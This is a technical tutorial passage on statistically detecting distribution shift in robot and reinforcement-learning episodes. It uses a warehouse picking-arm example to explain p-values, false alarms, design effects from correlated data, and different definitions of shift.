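# Detecting distribution shift in robot and reinforcement-learning episodes

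## Episodes, and what a shift detector does

Distribution shift is a change in the statistical distribution of the data a machine receives, between the conditions in which engineers trained or approved it and those in which it works. For example, a drone whose vision system learned from daytime pictures meets a shift when it flies at night. Robots produce data in episodes, as do reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. An episode is one run of a task, in which each moment depends on the one before, and episodes vary in length. Statistical tests for distribution shift are old, but the common ones assume independent measurements, which episodes do not provide. Anyone who monitors a robot or agent for shift has to decide what counts as a shift, how much data to examine, how to compare short runs with long ones, and which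 test to use.

How people can use an alarm depends on how soon it comes. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, sort the problem by timescale. During a run, an alarm can make the robot stop or switch to a safer behavior, such as landing a drone whose object detector is unreliable. Over months, engineers can decide which data to collect and label, and retrain on them. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, add returning to manual control and looking for the cause. Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, write for people who run many copies of one robot, such as a fleet of aircraft that take off from the same runways every day. They intend their alarm to guide decisions about the next deployments and prompt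 the manufacturer to improve the software, not to rescue a single run from a sudden event. Recalling the whole fleet would be the most expensive of these decisions, and an operator will want to know how often such alarms are false before making it.

### A picking arm

Suppose a robot arm in a warehouse lifts an item out of a bin with a suction cup and drops it into a tote. An *episode* is one run of this task. It starts from a reset, with a bin in place and the arm in its home position, and ends when the item is in the tote or on the floor, or when time runs out. A *time step* is one cycle of reading the sensors and acting, which the arm repeats ten times a second. The *observation* is the sensor data from one time step, here a camera image. The *action* is the command sent to the joints and the suction pump. The *reward* is a number the engineers assign to each time step, such as a point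 when the item lands in the tote and a small deduction for every time step before that. The *policy* is the rule for choosing an action from the observation, in practice a trained neural network. The *trajectory* is the full record of an episode's observations, actions and rewards, in order.

The operator has recorded 200 episodes under conditions she accepts. These are her *reference set*, the data she will compare all later data with. In 100 of them, the first grasp held and the episode took 100 time steps, or ten seconds. In the other 100, the item slipped, the arm had to go back for it, and the episode took 300 time steps. The reference set therefore has 40,000 images, which come from only 200 episodes.

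### The probability of a whole episode

No two trajectories are alike. What stays constant while nothing changes is the *episode distribution*, the probability distribution over whole trajectories, including their length. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of a run as a product of a starting term and a term for each time step. With the sensors included, and with $H$ for the number of time steps, it is

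$$p(\tau)=d_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}E(o_t\mid s_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid o_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

The *state* $s_t$ is everything at time step $t$ that affects what happens next, including the position of every item, the angles of the joints, and the condition of the suction cup. The formula follows the order of events in a run, which begins in some state. At each time step, the sensors turn the state into an observation $o_t$, the policy turns the observation into an action $a_t$, and physics turns the state and action into the next state.

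| Factor | On the picking arm | Something that would alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Start-state distribution $d_0$ | which items lie in the bin at reset, and how | a new supplier with glossier boxes |
| Sensor model $E$ | how light, lens and camera make an image of the scene | a smear on the lens |
| Policy $\pi$ | the network that maps each image to a motion | a software update |
| Transition distribution $T$ | how items slide and whether the suction holds | a worn suction cup |

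The length $H$ needs no separate factor because an episode stops at the first state that counts as success, failure or time-out, so the factors in the table already determine the mix of short and long episodes. The reward needs none either, because it is a fixed function of state and action. The operator does not record the state, so the probability of what she does record is the sum of $p(\tau)$ over all state sequences consistent with it. Levine and colleagues also allow for a policy that uses earlier observations, in which case $\pi$ depends on the whole sequence $o_0,\dots,o_t$.

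A change in one factor also changes data that seem to belong to another. Suppose the suction cup wears, and the first grasp now holds in 30 percent of episodes instead of 50. Only $T$ has changed, but 70 percent of episodes now run to 300 time steps, and the mean length rises from 200 to 240. The images change too, even though the camera works properly, because more of them show an arm going back for a fallen item. An alarm on the images therefore doesn't prove that the camera is faulty, and the operator has to choose which of these changes should count as a shift.

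### Independent data and exchangeable data

A detector needs an assumption about how data behave when nothing has changed. The usual one is that they are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), which means that every item comes from the same distribution and knowing some items gives no information about the rest. A weaker assumption, exchangeability, is often enough. Data are *exchangeable* if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution, that is, if $(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. All i.i.d. data are exchangeable, but not all exchangeable data are i.i.d., because exchangeable items are identically distributed but can depend on each other (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*).

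The picks in an episode can be exchangeable without being independent. For example, an arm takes two boxes and one bottle out of a bin in random order. Every order is equally likely, so the sequence is exchangeable, and each pick taken alone is the bottle with probability 1/3. But the second pick depends on the first. If the first is a box, the second is the bottle with probability 1/2. If the first is the bottle, the second cannot be, whereas two independent picks would both be bottles with probability 1/9.

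Episodes in real reference sets often depend on each other in a harmless way. All 200 may share the camera angle a technician happened to set, so knowing one episode helps to predict the others, but their order still carries no information. Exchangeability fails when order matters. If the warehouse handles bottles in the morning and boxes in the afternoon, neighbouring episodes resemble each other, and a test that assumes exchangeability may raise a false alarm.

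The choice of which units to treat as exchangeable also matters. Greenberg and Mannor assume that episodes are i.i.d., but not that the time steps within them are. Luo and colleagues also treat each episode as one data point, because images from the same run are strongly correlated.

### From a score to an alarm

A shift detector is a hypothesis test. The hypothesis under test is that the new episodes and the reference episodes are exchangeable, in other words that nothing has changed. The operator picks a *score*, a rule that turns an episode into one number, higher for stranger episodes. On the arm she might take the highest motor current during the run. She then needs to know how surprising a new score is, and for this she can use a *p-value*: a number so constructed that, when nothing has changed, it falls at or below any level $\alpha$ with probability at most $\alpha$. Bates, Candès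 and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study one that requires nothing but counting. With $n$ reference episodes, and with high scores as the suspicious ones, it is

$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of reference episodes that score at least as high}}{n+1}.$$

If three of the 200 reference episodes had a motor current at least as high as the new one's, $p$ is 4/201, or about 0.02. The operator sets a *threshold* in advance, say 0.05, and the alarm goes off when $p$ is at or below it. If the 201 episodes are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to hold any rank among them, so it lands in the top ten and triggers the alarm with probability 10/201, just under 5 percent. Without the added 1 in the formula, a new episode that outscored all 200 would get a p-value of zero and trigger an alarm at any threshold, although chance alone produces such an episode once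 in 201 times.

If the score is learned, the operator needs to train it on different episodes from the ones she ranks against, because a model tends to score its own training data as more normal than new data. Bates and colleagues train on one part of the data and rank against the rest. With an even split, the arm would have 100 episodes left for ranking, and no p-value could be smaller than 1/101. Bates and colleagues also stress that the 5 percent is an average over all the reference sets the operator might have recorded, but she has only one. For 200 i.i.d. episodes and a threshold of 0.05, the true false-alarm rate for her set will typically be between 3.5 and 6.5 percent. They offer p-values that hold for her particular set, with a confidence that the user chooses, though using them sometimes means missing more real outliers.

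An operator can test a batch of new episodes together by shuffling. She computes, for example, the difference in mean score between 20 new episodes and the 200 old ones, then mixes all 220, labels 20 of them at random as "new", and computes the difference again. After 999 shuffles, she counts how many gave a difference at least as large as the real one. If twelve did, the p-value is (1 + 12)/(1 + 999), or 0.013. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the p-value is valid for any statistic she fixes beforehand, so her choice of statistic affects only how well the test catches a real change.

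### False alarms, power and delay

A 5 percent limit per test is not very informative when an operator tests repeatedly. The *false alarm rate* is the probability of any alarm in a stated span of operation when nothing has changed. Suppose the operator reacts only when a new episode scores higher than all 200 reference episodes, which is the strictest rule the single-episode p-value allows. After 30 new episodes with no change, the highest of the 230 scores is equally likely to belong to any episode, so it belongs to a new one with probability 30/230, a false alarm rate of 13 percent. Lowering the rate to 5 percent over the same span would take 570 reference episodes. Greenberg and Mannor set their limit at 5 percent per 30 or 50 episodes, depending on the task. Luo and colleagues bound the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm, however long the deployment lasts, and set that bound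 at 1 percent in their experiments.

*Power* is the probability that a test raises an alarm when a given change has occurred, so a test's power depends on the change. For example, the worn suction cup raises the share of long episodes from 50 to 70 percent. A test that raises an alarm when at least 15 of 20 episodes are long does so in 2.1 percent of batches with a healthy cup and 42 percent with the worn one, so it misses the worn cup more often than not. Increasing the batch size to 40 and the alarm threshold to 27 long episodes raises the power to 70 percent and keeps the false alarm rate per batch about the same, at 1.9 percent.

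Detection takes longer with the larger batch. *Detection delay* is the number of time steps or episodes between a change and the alarm. If the operator tests one batch after another and the cup wears out at the start of a batch, the alarm comes after 48 episodes on average with batches of 20 and after 57 with batches of 40. But the smaller batches require two tests every 40 episodes instead of one, and their false alarm rate over that span is 4.1 percent, compared with 1.9 percent for the larger batches.

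Delay is the one quantity here that can't be guaranteed in advance. As Luo and colleagues explain, a shift can be so slight that no test could tell the two distributions apart quickly, so researchers measure delay by experiment. *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales* (2024) reports a trial on a free-flyer, a laboratory robot that stands in for a spacecraft. After a change in the robot's starting position, the new method raised an alarm after 18.2 time steps and an older one after 58.3. A detector that raised alarms constantly would have no delay, so the comparison is fair only because neither method raised an alarm when nothing had changed.

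The right balance between these quantities depends on the consequences of a mistake. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes a detector that lets the user set limits on both false alarms and missed shifts. The user would set a low limit on missed shifts when safety is at stake, and could relax it otherwise.

### AUROC

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers usually use the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly drawn shifted case gets a higher score than a randomly drawn unshifted one. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

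If two episodes with a worn cup score 0.9 and 0.4, and two with a healthy cup score 0.6 and 0.2, there are four ways to pair a worn-cup episode with a healthy one. The worn-cup episode scores higher, as it should, in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6. Three of the four pairs are therefore in the right order, and the AUROC is 0.75. *A Distributionally Robust Area Under Curve Maximization Model* (2020) defines AUROC by this count of pairs.

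The name comes from a second way to compute the same number, as the area under a curve. The curve plots the share of worn-cup episodes that trigger the alarm against the share of healthy ones that do, as the alarm threshold falls from above 0.9. It rises to one half at a threshold of 0.9, moves right to one half at 0.6, rises to 1 at 0.4 and moves right to 1 at 0.2. The area under it is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) proves that the two methods agree for continuous scores in general.

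AUROC has a serious weakness for an operator, because it summarizes performance over all thresholds and she will run the detector at only one. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026) cautions that two classifiers with the same AUROC can differ at the threshold that matters. For example, two detectors might score the same four shifted and four unshifted episodes. The first gives its highest score to an unshifted episode and ranks the four shifted ones directly below it. The second ranks three shifted episodes at the top and the fourth at the bottom. Both put 12 of the 16 pairs of shifted and unshifted episodes in the right order, so both have an AUROC of 0.75. If the operator can accept no false alarms among those four unshifted episodes, the first detector catches none of the shifted ones and the second catches three. AUROC also doesn't measure delay, because it compares scores without regard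 to when they became available.

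## Why observations within an episode are not independent samples

Images from the same episode are not i.i.d., so the picking arm's operator cannot treat her 40,000 reference images as 40,000 independent samples. If she could, standard tests could pick up very small changes. Neighbouring images are correlated. If the camera shows a box hanging from the suction cup, it will almost certainly show the same box a tenth of a second later. The distribution of images also changes with the time step, since every episode starts with the arm in its home position and most end with it over the tote. The policy's actions affect later images too. If the arm knocks a bottle over, the images that follow will show the bottle on its side.

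### Measurements on simulated robots

Greenberg and Mannor measured how a trained agent's rewards depend on each other and on the time step. One of their agents controlled HalfCheetah, a simulated two-dimensional animal that has to run as fast as possible. They kept its policy fixed, recorded 10,000 episodes of 1,000 time steps, and averaged the rewards over blocks of 25 time steps, which gave 40 averages per episode. They then computed the variance of each average across episodes and the correlations between the averages.

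Rewards hundreds of time steps apart were still correlated. The strength of the correlation depended on where the two time steps lay in the episode as well as on the distance between them. A single curve of correlation against distance, the usual summary of a time series, therefore cannot describe these data. Describing them requires a table with an entry for every pair of time steps, and Greenberg and Mannor later use this table to weight the rewards in their test for worsening performance. The variance also kept changing during the episode and did not seem to settle before the end.

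The differences in variance were far larger in Pendulum, where the agent has to keep a pendulum upright for 200 time steps. The variance at one time step was up to 100,000 times the variance at another, so the standard deviations differed by a factor of up to about 300. The same drop in reward could therefore be normal at one time step and very unusual at another.

Correlations can last this long even in a Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Greenberg and Mannor point out that long-term correlations can still carry information when nobody observes the full state. For example, the operator does not record the weight of the item in the arm's suction cup, but a heavy item raises the motor current at every time step while the arm carries it.

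### How actions change later data

*Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) shows that differences in a robot's actions alone can change whether an episode succeeds. The paper's robot policy draws its actions partly at random, and the researchers ran it three times from each simulated starting condition. Depending on the task, 39 to 60 percent of starting conditions led to both successes and failures. The simulator added no randomness. When the researchers also fixed the policy's random draws, all three runs agreed for each of 100 starting conditions.

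Errors can also make further errors more likely. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this by adding a fixed amount $k$ to the robot's error rate after every error, because each one takes the robot further from the situations it trained on. If the rate starts at $\varepsilon_0$, it reaches 100 percent after $(1-\varepsilon_0)/k$ errors. If $\varepsilon_0$ and $k$ are both 5 percent, the robot makes its first error after 20 time steps on average and its nineteenth after 71, and from then on it errs at every step. At a constant rate of 5 percent, it would make three or four errors in those 71 steps. The model is deliberately simple, and real robots often recover, but it explains why a run of strange images late in an episode may all stem from one mistake.

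### The cost of ignoring correlation

Suppose the operator records 50 new episodes of 200 time steps each and measures the brightness of all 10,000 images. Nothing has changed since the reference set. The brightness of image $i$ in episode $j$ is

$$Y_{ij}=\mu+u_j+e_{ij},$$

where $\mu$ is the long-run average, $u_j$ is an offset that all images of the episode share, perhaps because of the color of the item, and $e_{ij}$ is the variation from image to image. Aarts, Dolan and colleagues (2015), in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect while optimizing power*, use the same model in neuroscience, where researchers often take many measurements from one animal. If the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 and the variation between images has one of 3, the correlation between any two images of an episode is

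$$\rho=\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma_u^2+\sigma_e^2}=\frac{1}{1+9}=0.1.$$

This is small enough to overlook in a plot. To find its effect on the average, take the sum of the $m$ images in one episode. Its variance is $m\sigma^2$ from the single images, with $\sigma^2$ for the total variance of one image, plus $m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$ from the pairs. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of the episode's mean, and averaging over $k$ independent episodes divides it by $k$:

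$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar Y)=\frac{\sigma^2}{km}\,\bigl[1+(m-1)\rho\bigr].$$

If the images were independent, the variance would be only $\sigma^2/km$. The factor in brackets is the *design effect*, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces to Kish's 1965 work on surveys that sample several people from each neighborhood. In the example, it is 1 + 199 × 0.1 = 20.9, so the 10,000 images estimate the average brightness only as precisely as about 480 independent images would (10,000/20.9).

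The operator runs a two-sided z-test. She divides the difference between the new mean and the known reference mean by the standard error, and raises an alarm if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With independent data, the false alarm rate is 5 percent. But if she wrongly assumes independence, her standard error is too small by a factor of √20.9, or 4.57. Her thresholds then lie only 1.96/4.57 = 0.43 true standard errors from zero, and if the difference is normally distributed, the false alarm rate is 67 percent.

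Making the episodes longer adds little independent data. If each episode lasted 400 time steps, the operator would have 20,000 images, equivalent to about 490 independent ones, and even much longer episodes could not raise that equivalent above 500. Recording 100 episodes of the original length instead of 50 would double the original equivalent to about 960.

Keeping fewer images is a common fix, but whether it works depends on the source of the correlation. If an offset lasts through the whole episode, keeping every tenth image leaves 20 per episode and a design effect of 2.9, and the false alarm rate is still 25 percent. If instead neighbouring images have a correlation of 0.9, which falls by a tenth with every further time step, the average correlation over all pairs is 0.086. With every image kept, the design effect is 18, almost as high as it was for the offset. But images 50 time steps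 apart are nearly independent, so keeping one in 50 solves the problem. Correlations like those in HalfCheetah last for hundreds of time steps, so images far enough apart to be nearly independent are few.

Saravanan, Berman and Sober (2020), in *Application of the hierarchical bootstrap to multi-level data in neuroscience*, found similar false alarm rates by simulation. They split 1,000 simulated animals at random into two groups, gave each animal its own offset, and compared the groups with a t-test that treated every measurement as independent. Although there was no real difference between the groups and the significance level was 5 percent, the test gave a false alarm in about 46 percent of trials with 10 measurements per animal and in almost 96 percent with 3,000. With the variances they used, about 9 between animals and 5 within, the design effect predicts false alarm rates of 45 and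 96 percent.

Roboticists can also mistake overlapping stretches of data for independent samples. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) tested whether a simulator predicts a walking robot's behavior better if it learns from its own predictions. The first test used overlapping trajectories and found that it does. When the researchers repeated the test using only independent trajectories, the results were inconclusive in all eight ways they tried. They withdrew the claim, but later confirmed it with a test that predicted further ahead and used 20 independent trajectories.

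### Averages and thresholds

The figure of 480 applies to an average. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (Noonan, 2026) shows that an operator who sets an alarm at the 95th percentile of her reference scores needs a different number, which depends on whether two observations from the same episode tend to fall on the same side of the threshold. If brightness is normally distributed, a correlation of 0.1 in brightness becomes a correlation of only 0.026 in whether images exceed the 95th percentile. The design effect drops to 6.1, and the same 10,000 images are equivalent to about 1,640 independent ones. In Noonan's data, 1,000 rows of text drawn as whole documents were equivalent to about 217 independent rows at the median and 621 at the 95th percentile.

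The correlation between scores can miss dependence that affects a threshold. Noonan constructs pairs of scores between 0 and 1 in which half of the pairs are identical and the other half are mirror images, such as 0.95 and 0.05. The scores have zero correlation. But with a threshold at the 90th percentile, whether one score exceeds it has a correlation of 4/9 with whether the other does, because identical scores always fall on the same side. An operator who checked only the correlation between scores would conclude that no correction was needed. Noonan's formula is an approximation for many clusters, so it is of little use for a reference set from a handful of episodes.

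Ranking has the same problem. The p-value from counting reference scores generally loses its guarantee if the operator ranks a new image among all 40,000 old ones. The old images share episodes with one another, while the new image comes from a separate episode, so the images are not exchangeable. The guarantee still holds if she ranks whole episodes.

### One number per episode

The simplest remedy is to reduce each episode to a single number, such as its mean brightness, and test the 50 means. Correlation within an episode can then no longer cause false alarms, because each episode counts once. Luo and colleagues instead draw one random image from each run of about 30. This is also valid, but it wastes data when estimating an average. In the brightness example, 50 single images give a standard error three times as large as 50 episode means.

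A *multilevel model* keeps all the observations and estimates the variation within and between episodes separately. Aarts and colleagues prefer it to averaging because they expect it to have more power. McNabb and Murayama (2021) object in *Unnecessary reliance on multilevel modelling to analyse nested data in neuroscience* that the two approaches are mathematically equivalent when all clusters have the same size. Saravanan and colleagues found more power for multilevel models in simulations with equal clusters, but when there were few animals, the models also produced false alarms more than 5 percent of the time, so at least part of the extra power came from a less strict test. The operator loses nothing by averaging when episodes have equal lengths. When lengths differ, she also has to decide how much weight to give a long episode.

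Resampling is another option. Saravanan and colleagues draw animals at random with replacement, then draw measurements within each chosen animal. Drawing time steps this way would scramble their order within an episode, so Greenberg and Mannor resample only whole episodes.

### When episodes depend on each other

All of these remedies assume that the episodes are independent or at least exchangeable, and robot episodes often violate this assumption too. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, says trials may be correlated because they share setups or operators, or because the robot operates continuously. It calculates that distinguishing a 60 percent success rate from a 70 percent one takes about 356 independent trials per policy, at a 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power. If the trials come in sessions of 20, with a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same session, the design effect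 is 2.9 and the required number rises to about 1,030.

This dependence is easy to miss because each episode can look normal. *Generalized Fitted Q-Iteration with Clustered Data* (2025) describes a model in which trajectories from the same cluster depend on each other, even though each one alone follows an ordinary Markov decision process. The expected total reward is the same as for independent trajectories, so the operator's averages are unbiased, but she is too confident in them.

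Suppose the 200 reference episodes come from ten bins, with 20 picks from each, and scores from the same bin have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 4.8, so the 200 episodes carry about as much information as 42 independent ones. The remedy is to treat each bin as one sample, averaging the scores of its 20 episodes and ranking the new bin's average against those of the reference bins. With ten reference bins, however, no p-value can be smaller than 1/11. An alarm at the 5 percent level requires at least 19.

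If she is testing a change she can switch on and off, such as a new suction cup, she can compare both cups in every bin so that differences between bins cancel out. But the effect of the new cup may also vary between bins, for example if it helps with boxes but not bottles. Aarts and colleagues found that ignoring this variation can raise the false positive rate from 5 percent to between 20 and 50 percent. She can avoid this by calculating one difference per bin and testing those differences.

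If the arm rides on a battery-powered cart, it may move more slowly towards the end of each charge. Episodes late in a charge then resemble each other and differ from early ones, so their order matters. The operator can account for this by comparing episodes from the same point in the charge. If her reference set covers 20 charges of ten episodes each, she ranks the tenth episode of a new charge against the 20 earlier tenth episodes. The smallest possible p-value is then 1/21, just under 5 percent.

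This works only for causes she knows about. *Mulligan* (2026) cites a robot policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials and then, after an unrelated change to the lab, in none of 8 from identical starting positions. *Mulligan* therefore alternates the policies it compares within one session, so that any such change affects them all. Simulations can drift too. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, eleven rounds with identical code and the same 324 trials had success rates spread over 14.5 percentage points, where independent trials would have given about 9. The 324 trials were three repeats of 108 starting conditions, which explains only part of the excess. The researchers saw no trend over time and do not name a cause. Someone who had compared one round before a software update with one after it could easily have attributed the difference to the update.

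Each episode should start from a new random draw from the start-state distribution. If a robot is picking boxes from a bin and nobody rearranges the bin between episodes, each episode starts from whatever the last one left behind. A box jammed in a corner during one episode can stay there for the next ten, so those episodes are not independent. The operator can either restore the scene between episodes, by refilling the bin at random, or treat everything between two full resets as one unit. *ScaleEvals* (2026) uses the second approach for robots that keep operating without resets. It divides their work into independent sessions and gives each policy the same initial scene and the same amount of time.

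Suppose five arms supplied the 200 episodes, 160 from one and 10 from each of the others, and that episodes from the same arm have a correlation of 0.1. For clusters of unequal size, Noonan replaces $m$ in the design effect by $\sum m_j^2/\sum m_j$, a classical correction that gives large clusters more influence because they contain more pairs. This corrected size is 130, although the average arm supplied only 40 episodes. The design effect is therefore 13.9, and the 200 episodes are worth about 14 independent ones. Averaging within each arm first and then weighting the five arms equally doubles this to about 29. Adding arms would help much more than adding episodes from the busiest one. If the question is only whether the busiest arm has changed, the operator should compare it with its own past and exclude the other four.

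When a policy keeps learning, each episode changes the robot that produces the next. *Who Taught the Robot That?* (2026) simulated a delivery robot that learns from several users' corrections, with and without one particular user. That user's presence changed why and in what situations the other users corrected the robot, but not how often, so a monitor that only counted corrections would not have detected the difference.

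Freezing the policy removes the problem, and Greenberg and Mannor's test requires it. In a blog post on that work, Greenberg gives the usual order for risky applications as training, freezing, testing and then deployment. If the policy has to keep learning, the operator can compare new episodes only with recent ones. *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026) describes the tradeoff for a related learning problem, where a longer window of past data reduces noise but includes more data from a policy that no longer exists. A moving window can also hide gradual shifts. If a suction cup wears out over months, the reference data will include the wear too, and the detector may never raise an alarm. It is safer to update the policy in steps, record a new reference set after each update, and keep the policy fixed until the next one.

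## Choosing what must change for it to count as a shift

Even with a frozen policy and a good reference set, the operator has to decide which changes should raise an alarm. Haider, Roscher and colleagues wrote in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2023) that reinforcement learning had no common understanding of "out-of-distribution", the usual term for data unlike those a system learned from. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues report in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) that earlier studies had still not reached a consensus. Different studies focused on randomness in the environment, corrupted observations, unfamiliar states or altered physical conditions, and a detector for one of these can miss another.

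### Five definitions

Under the broadest definition, any change in the episode distribution is a shift. With "ref" for the reference conditions and "new" for deployment, this means

$$P_{\text{new}}(\tau)\neq P_{\text{ref}}(\tau).$$

Luo and colleagues take this approach when they count any loss of exchangeability between new and old episodes as a shift. The best reason to use this definition is that it covers every kind of change. If the episodes are independent and their distribution has not changed, no analysis of the recordings can find a difference. But an alarm doesn't identify the cause. A test may also need many episodes to detect the difference that matters, because each trajectory from the picking arm contains 100 or 300 images and two sets of episodes can therefore differ in many ways.

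The operator could instead compare matching moments, such as the tenth image of every new episode with the tenth image of every reference episode. A shift is then a change at any time step:

$$P_{\text{new}}(o_t)\neq P_{\text{ref}}(o_t)\quad\text{for some }t.$$

This definition reveals normal events that happen at the wrong time. The arm is often over the tote, but it should not be there one second into an episode, before it can have picked anything up. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) come close to this definition in *Can you trust your Agent?*, with a measure that sums the distances between two trajectories at each time step. Its weakness, they explain, is that a path with the same shape as the training data, but some distance away, counts as stranger than a nearby path with an entirely different shape. Delays cause a similar problem. If the arm starts every episode half a second late,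 nearly every time step differs, although the arm does the same work.

Pooling all time steps of all episodes removes the dependence on timing. The visitation distribution is the share of time steps at which the robot makes a given observation:

$$d(o)=\frac{\mathbb E[\text{time steps per episode with observation }o]}{\mathbb E[\text{time steps per episode}]}.$$

A shift means that $d_{\text{new}}\neq d_{\text{ref}}$. Prashant and colleagues find this definition, with states in place of observations, in work on offline reinforcement learning, where a program learns only from recorded data. The reason is that a policy tends to be unreliable in states that are rare in its training data, no matter when in an episode they occur.

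Prashant and colleagues themselves start from the transition distribution. In their definition, a shift has occurred if

$$\mathbb P\bigl(T_{\text{ref}}(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\neq T_{\text{new}}(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\bigr)>\delta.$$

Under this definition, a shift has occurred when the robot's actions have different consequences than they had in training in more than a tolerated share $\delta$ of cases. Haider and colleagues (2023) also require a change in the transitions. This definition is useful because it separates changes in the world from changes in the robot's choices. After an alarm, the operator knows that the same action in the same state now leads to something else, so she can look for a physical cause. She has to estimate the consequences in training and the current ones from a limited number of transitions, and the estimates will never match exactly, so she also has to decide how large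 a difference matters.

Prashant and colleagues then widen their definition to include states whose outcome is hard to predict even when nothing has changed. The new condition holds if the next state differs, with a probability above $\delta$, from the one expected after training:

$$\mathbb P\bigl(\mathbb E_{T_{\text{ref}}}[s']\neq s'_{\text{new}}\bigr)>\delta.$$

If the states are discrete, the most frequent next state can replace the expected one. Counting departures from that state as shifts makes sense for a robot that should avoid unpredictable situations, but it no longer defines change. The picking arm's first grasp slips half the time under the conditions the operator accepts. Whichever outcome she treats as expected, a healthy arm will depart from it in half of all episodes and so meet the condition. To find out whether the arm has changed, she should use the narrower version.

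In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues count only changes that make the robot perform worse. Each episode has a cost between 0 and 1. For a grasping robot, this might be 0 if it lifts the object and 1 if it doesn't. A shift has occurred if the policy's average cost has risen:

$$\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[C(\pi)]>\mathbb E_{\text{ref}}[C(\pi)].$$

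Greenberg and Mannor similarly look for a fall in rewards. Any alarm under this definition concerns something the operator cares about, provided she has chosen the cost well. Suppose the worn suction cup makes the arm slower, but every item still reaches the tote. A cost that records only success or failure stays at 0, but the arm's reward also reflects the time taken. If each time step deducts 0.001, the average reward falls from 0.80 to 0.76 as the mean episode length rises from 200 to 240 time steps.

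### Changes that a definition can miss

Suppose a lamp over the bin is either off (0) or on (1) at each of an episode's four time steps. In the reference episodes, the lamp switches once, halfway through, so the record is 0011 or 1100 with equal chance. Then a cable comes loose and the lamp flickers, which gives 0101 or 1010 with equal chance. The lamp is still on in half of the episodes at every time step, and the pooled data still contain as many ones as zeros. Yet none of the new episodes could have come from the reference distribution. The monitor by Luo and colleagues, which gets one random image per run, could not have detected this flicker, although their definition of shift covers it.

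Comparing transitions would reveal the loose cable. In the reference episodes, the lamp stays as it was in two out of three transitions, and now it never does. But comparing transitions between observations can miss changes too. Suppose each episode has three readings and the reference episodes are 000, 011, 101 and 110, all equally likely, so the number of ones is always even. The new episodes are 001, 010, 100 and 111, also equally likely, so the number of ones is always odd. Any two of the three readings show all four combinations equally often in both sets, so the transitions look the same. Only a comparison of whole episodes shows the difference. This is possible because a reading is not the full state. With the full state, any change in the episodes must come from a change in the start states, the sensors, the policy or the transitions.

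The order of events can also change without affecting the visitation distribution, which pools all time steps. If every reference episode is 0011 and every new one is 1100, the visitation distribution is the same, but the distribution at every time step is different. The visitation distribution is the average of the distributions at each time step, so it cannot change unless at least one of them does.

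A new mix of start states changes visitation but not transitions. Suppose half of the arm's items are boxes and half are bottles, and its first grasp holds 70 percent of the boxes and 30 percent of the bottles, or 50 percent of all items. If the warehouse switches to bottles only, the first grasp holds in 30 percent of episodes and the mean episode length rises to 240 time steps. These figures match those for the worn suction cup, although the arm handles bottles as well as before. The operator can tell the two cases apart by checking each type of item separately. With a healthy cup, the first grasp still holds 30 percent of bottles. A worn cup might hold only 10 percent of bottles and 50 percent of boxes, which would also average 30 percent with the old mix.

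A policy update can change which states a robot visits even if the environment stays the same. If new software makes the arm approach items from the left, the camera records different images, but items slide and stick as before. Haider and colleagues (2024) give the example of an arm that throws boxes instead of picking them up, and so encounters totally different states in the same environment. After an update, the operator expects the images to change and is more interested in whether the transitions have changed. But a model of the transitions learned under the old policy may predict the results of new actions badly, so a detector that uses it can raise an alarm just because the actions are unfamiliar. A detector can also miss a real change in the transitions. If a joint wears only at angles the policy never uses, no episode will contain evidence of the wear until an update moves the joint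 to those angles.

Whether a change affects the transitions also depends on what the state includes. If the state includes everything that affects what happens next, a heavier item or a worn cup means a different state, and the transitions follow the same rules as before. In practice, the state includes only what the operator can measure. If she measures only positions and speeds, the same measured state and action lead to a different result when the item is heavier, so the change appears in the transitions.

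An experiment by Haider and colleagues (2024) shows how much this choice matters. They trained a simulated arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, using 25 numbers that described the target and the positions and movements of the box and gripper. The arm succeeded in 99 of 100 episodes. They then changed the task in five ways and compared several detectors, including a state detector, which checked whether individual states resembled those in the training data, and a transition detector, which predicted the next state from the current state and action. When the box was 20 times as heavy, the arm dropped it dangerously in 30 of 100 episodes. The transition detector gave warning early enough to prevent 43 percent of these accidents, and the state detector only 10 percent. When the box instead started near the edge of the table, the state detector could prevent 92 percent of accidents and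 the transition detector 75 percent. That test had only 12 accidents, so the difference is two accidents, but one would expect the state detector to do better there because the starting position changes which states occur, not how one state leads to the next.

### Sensory and semantic shifts

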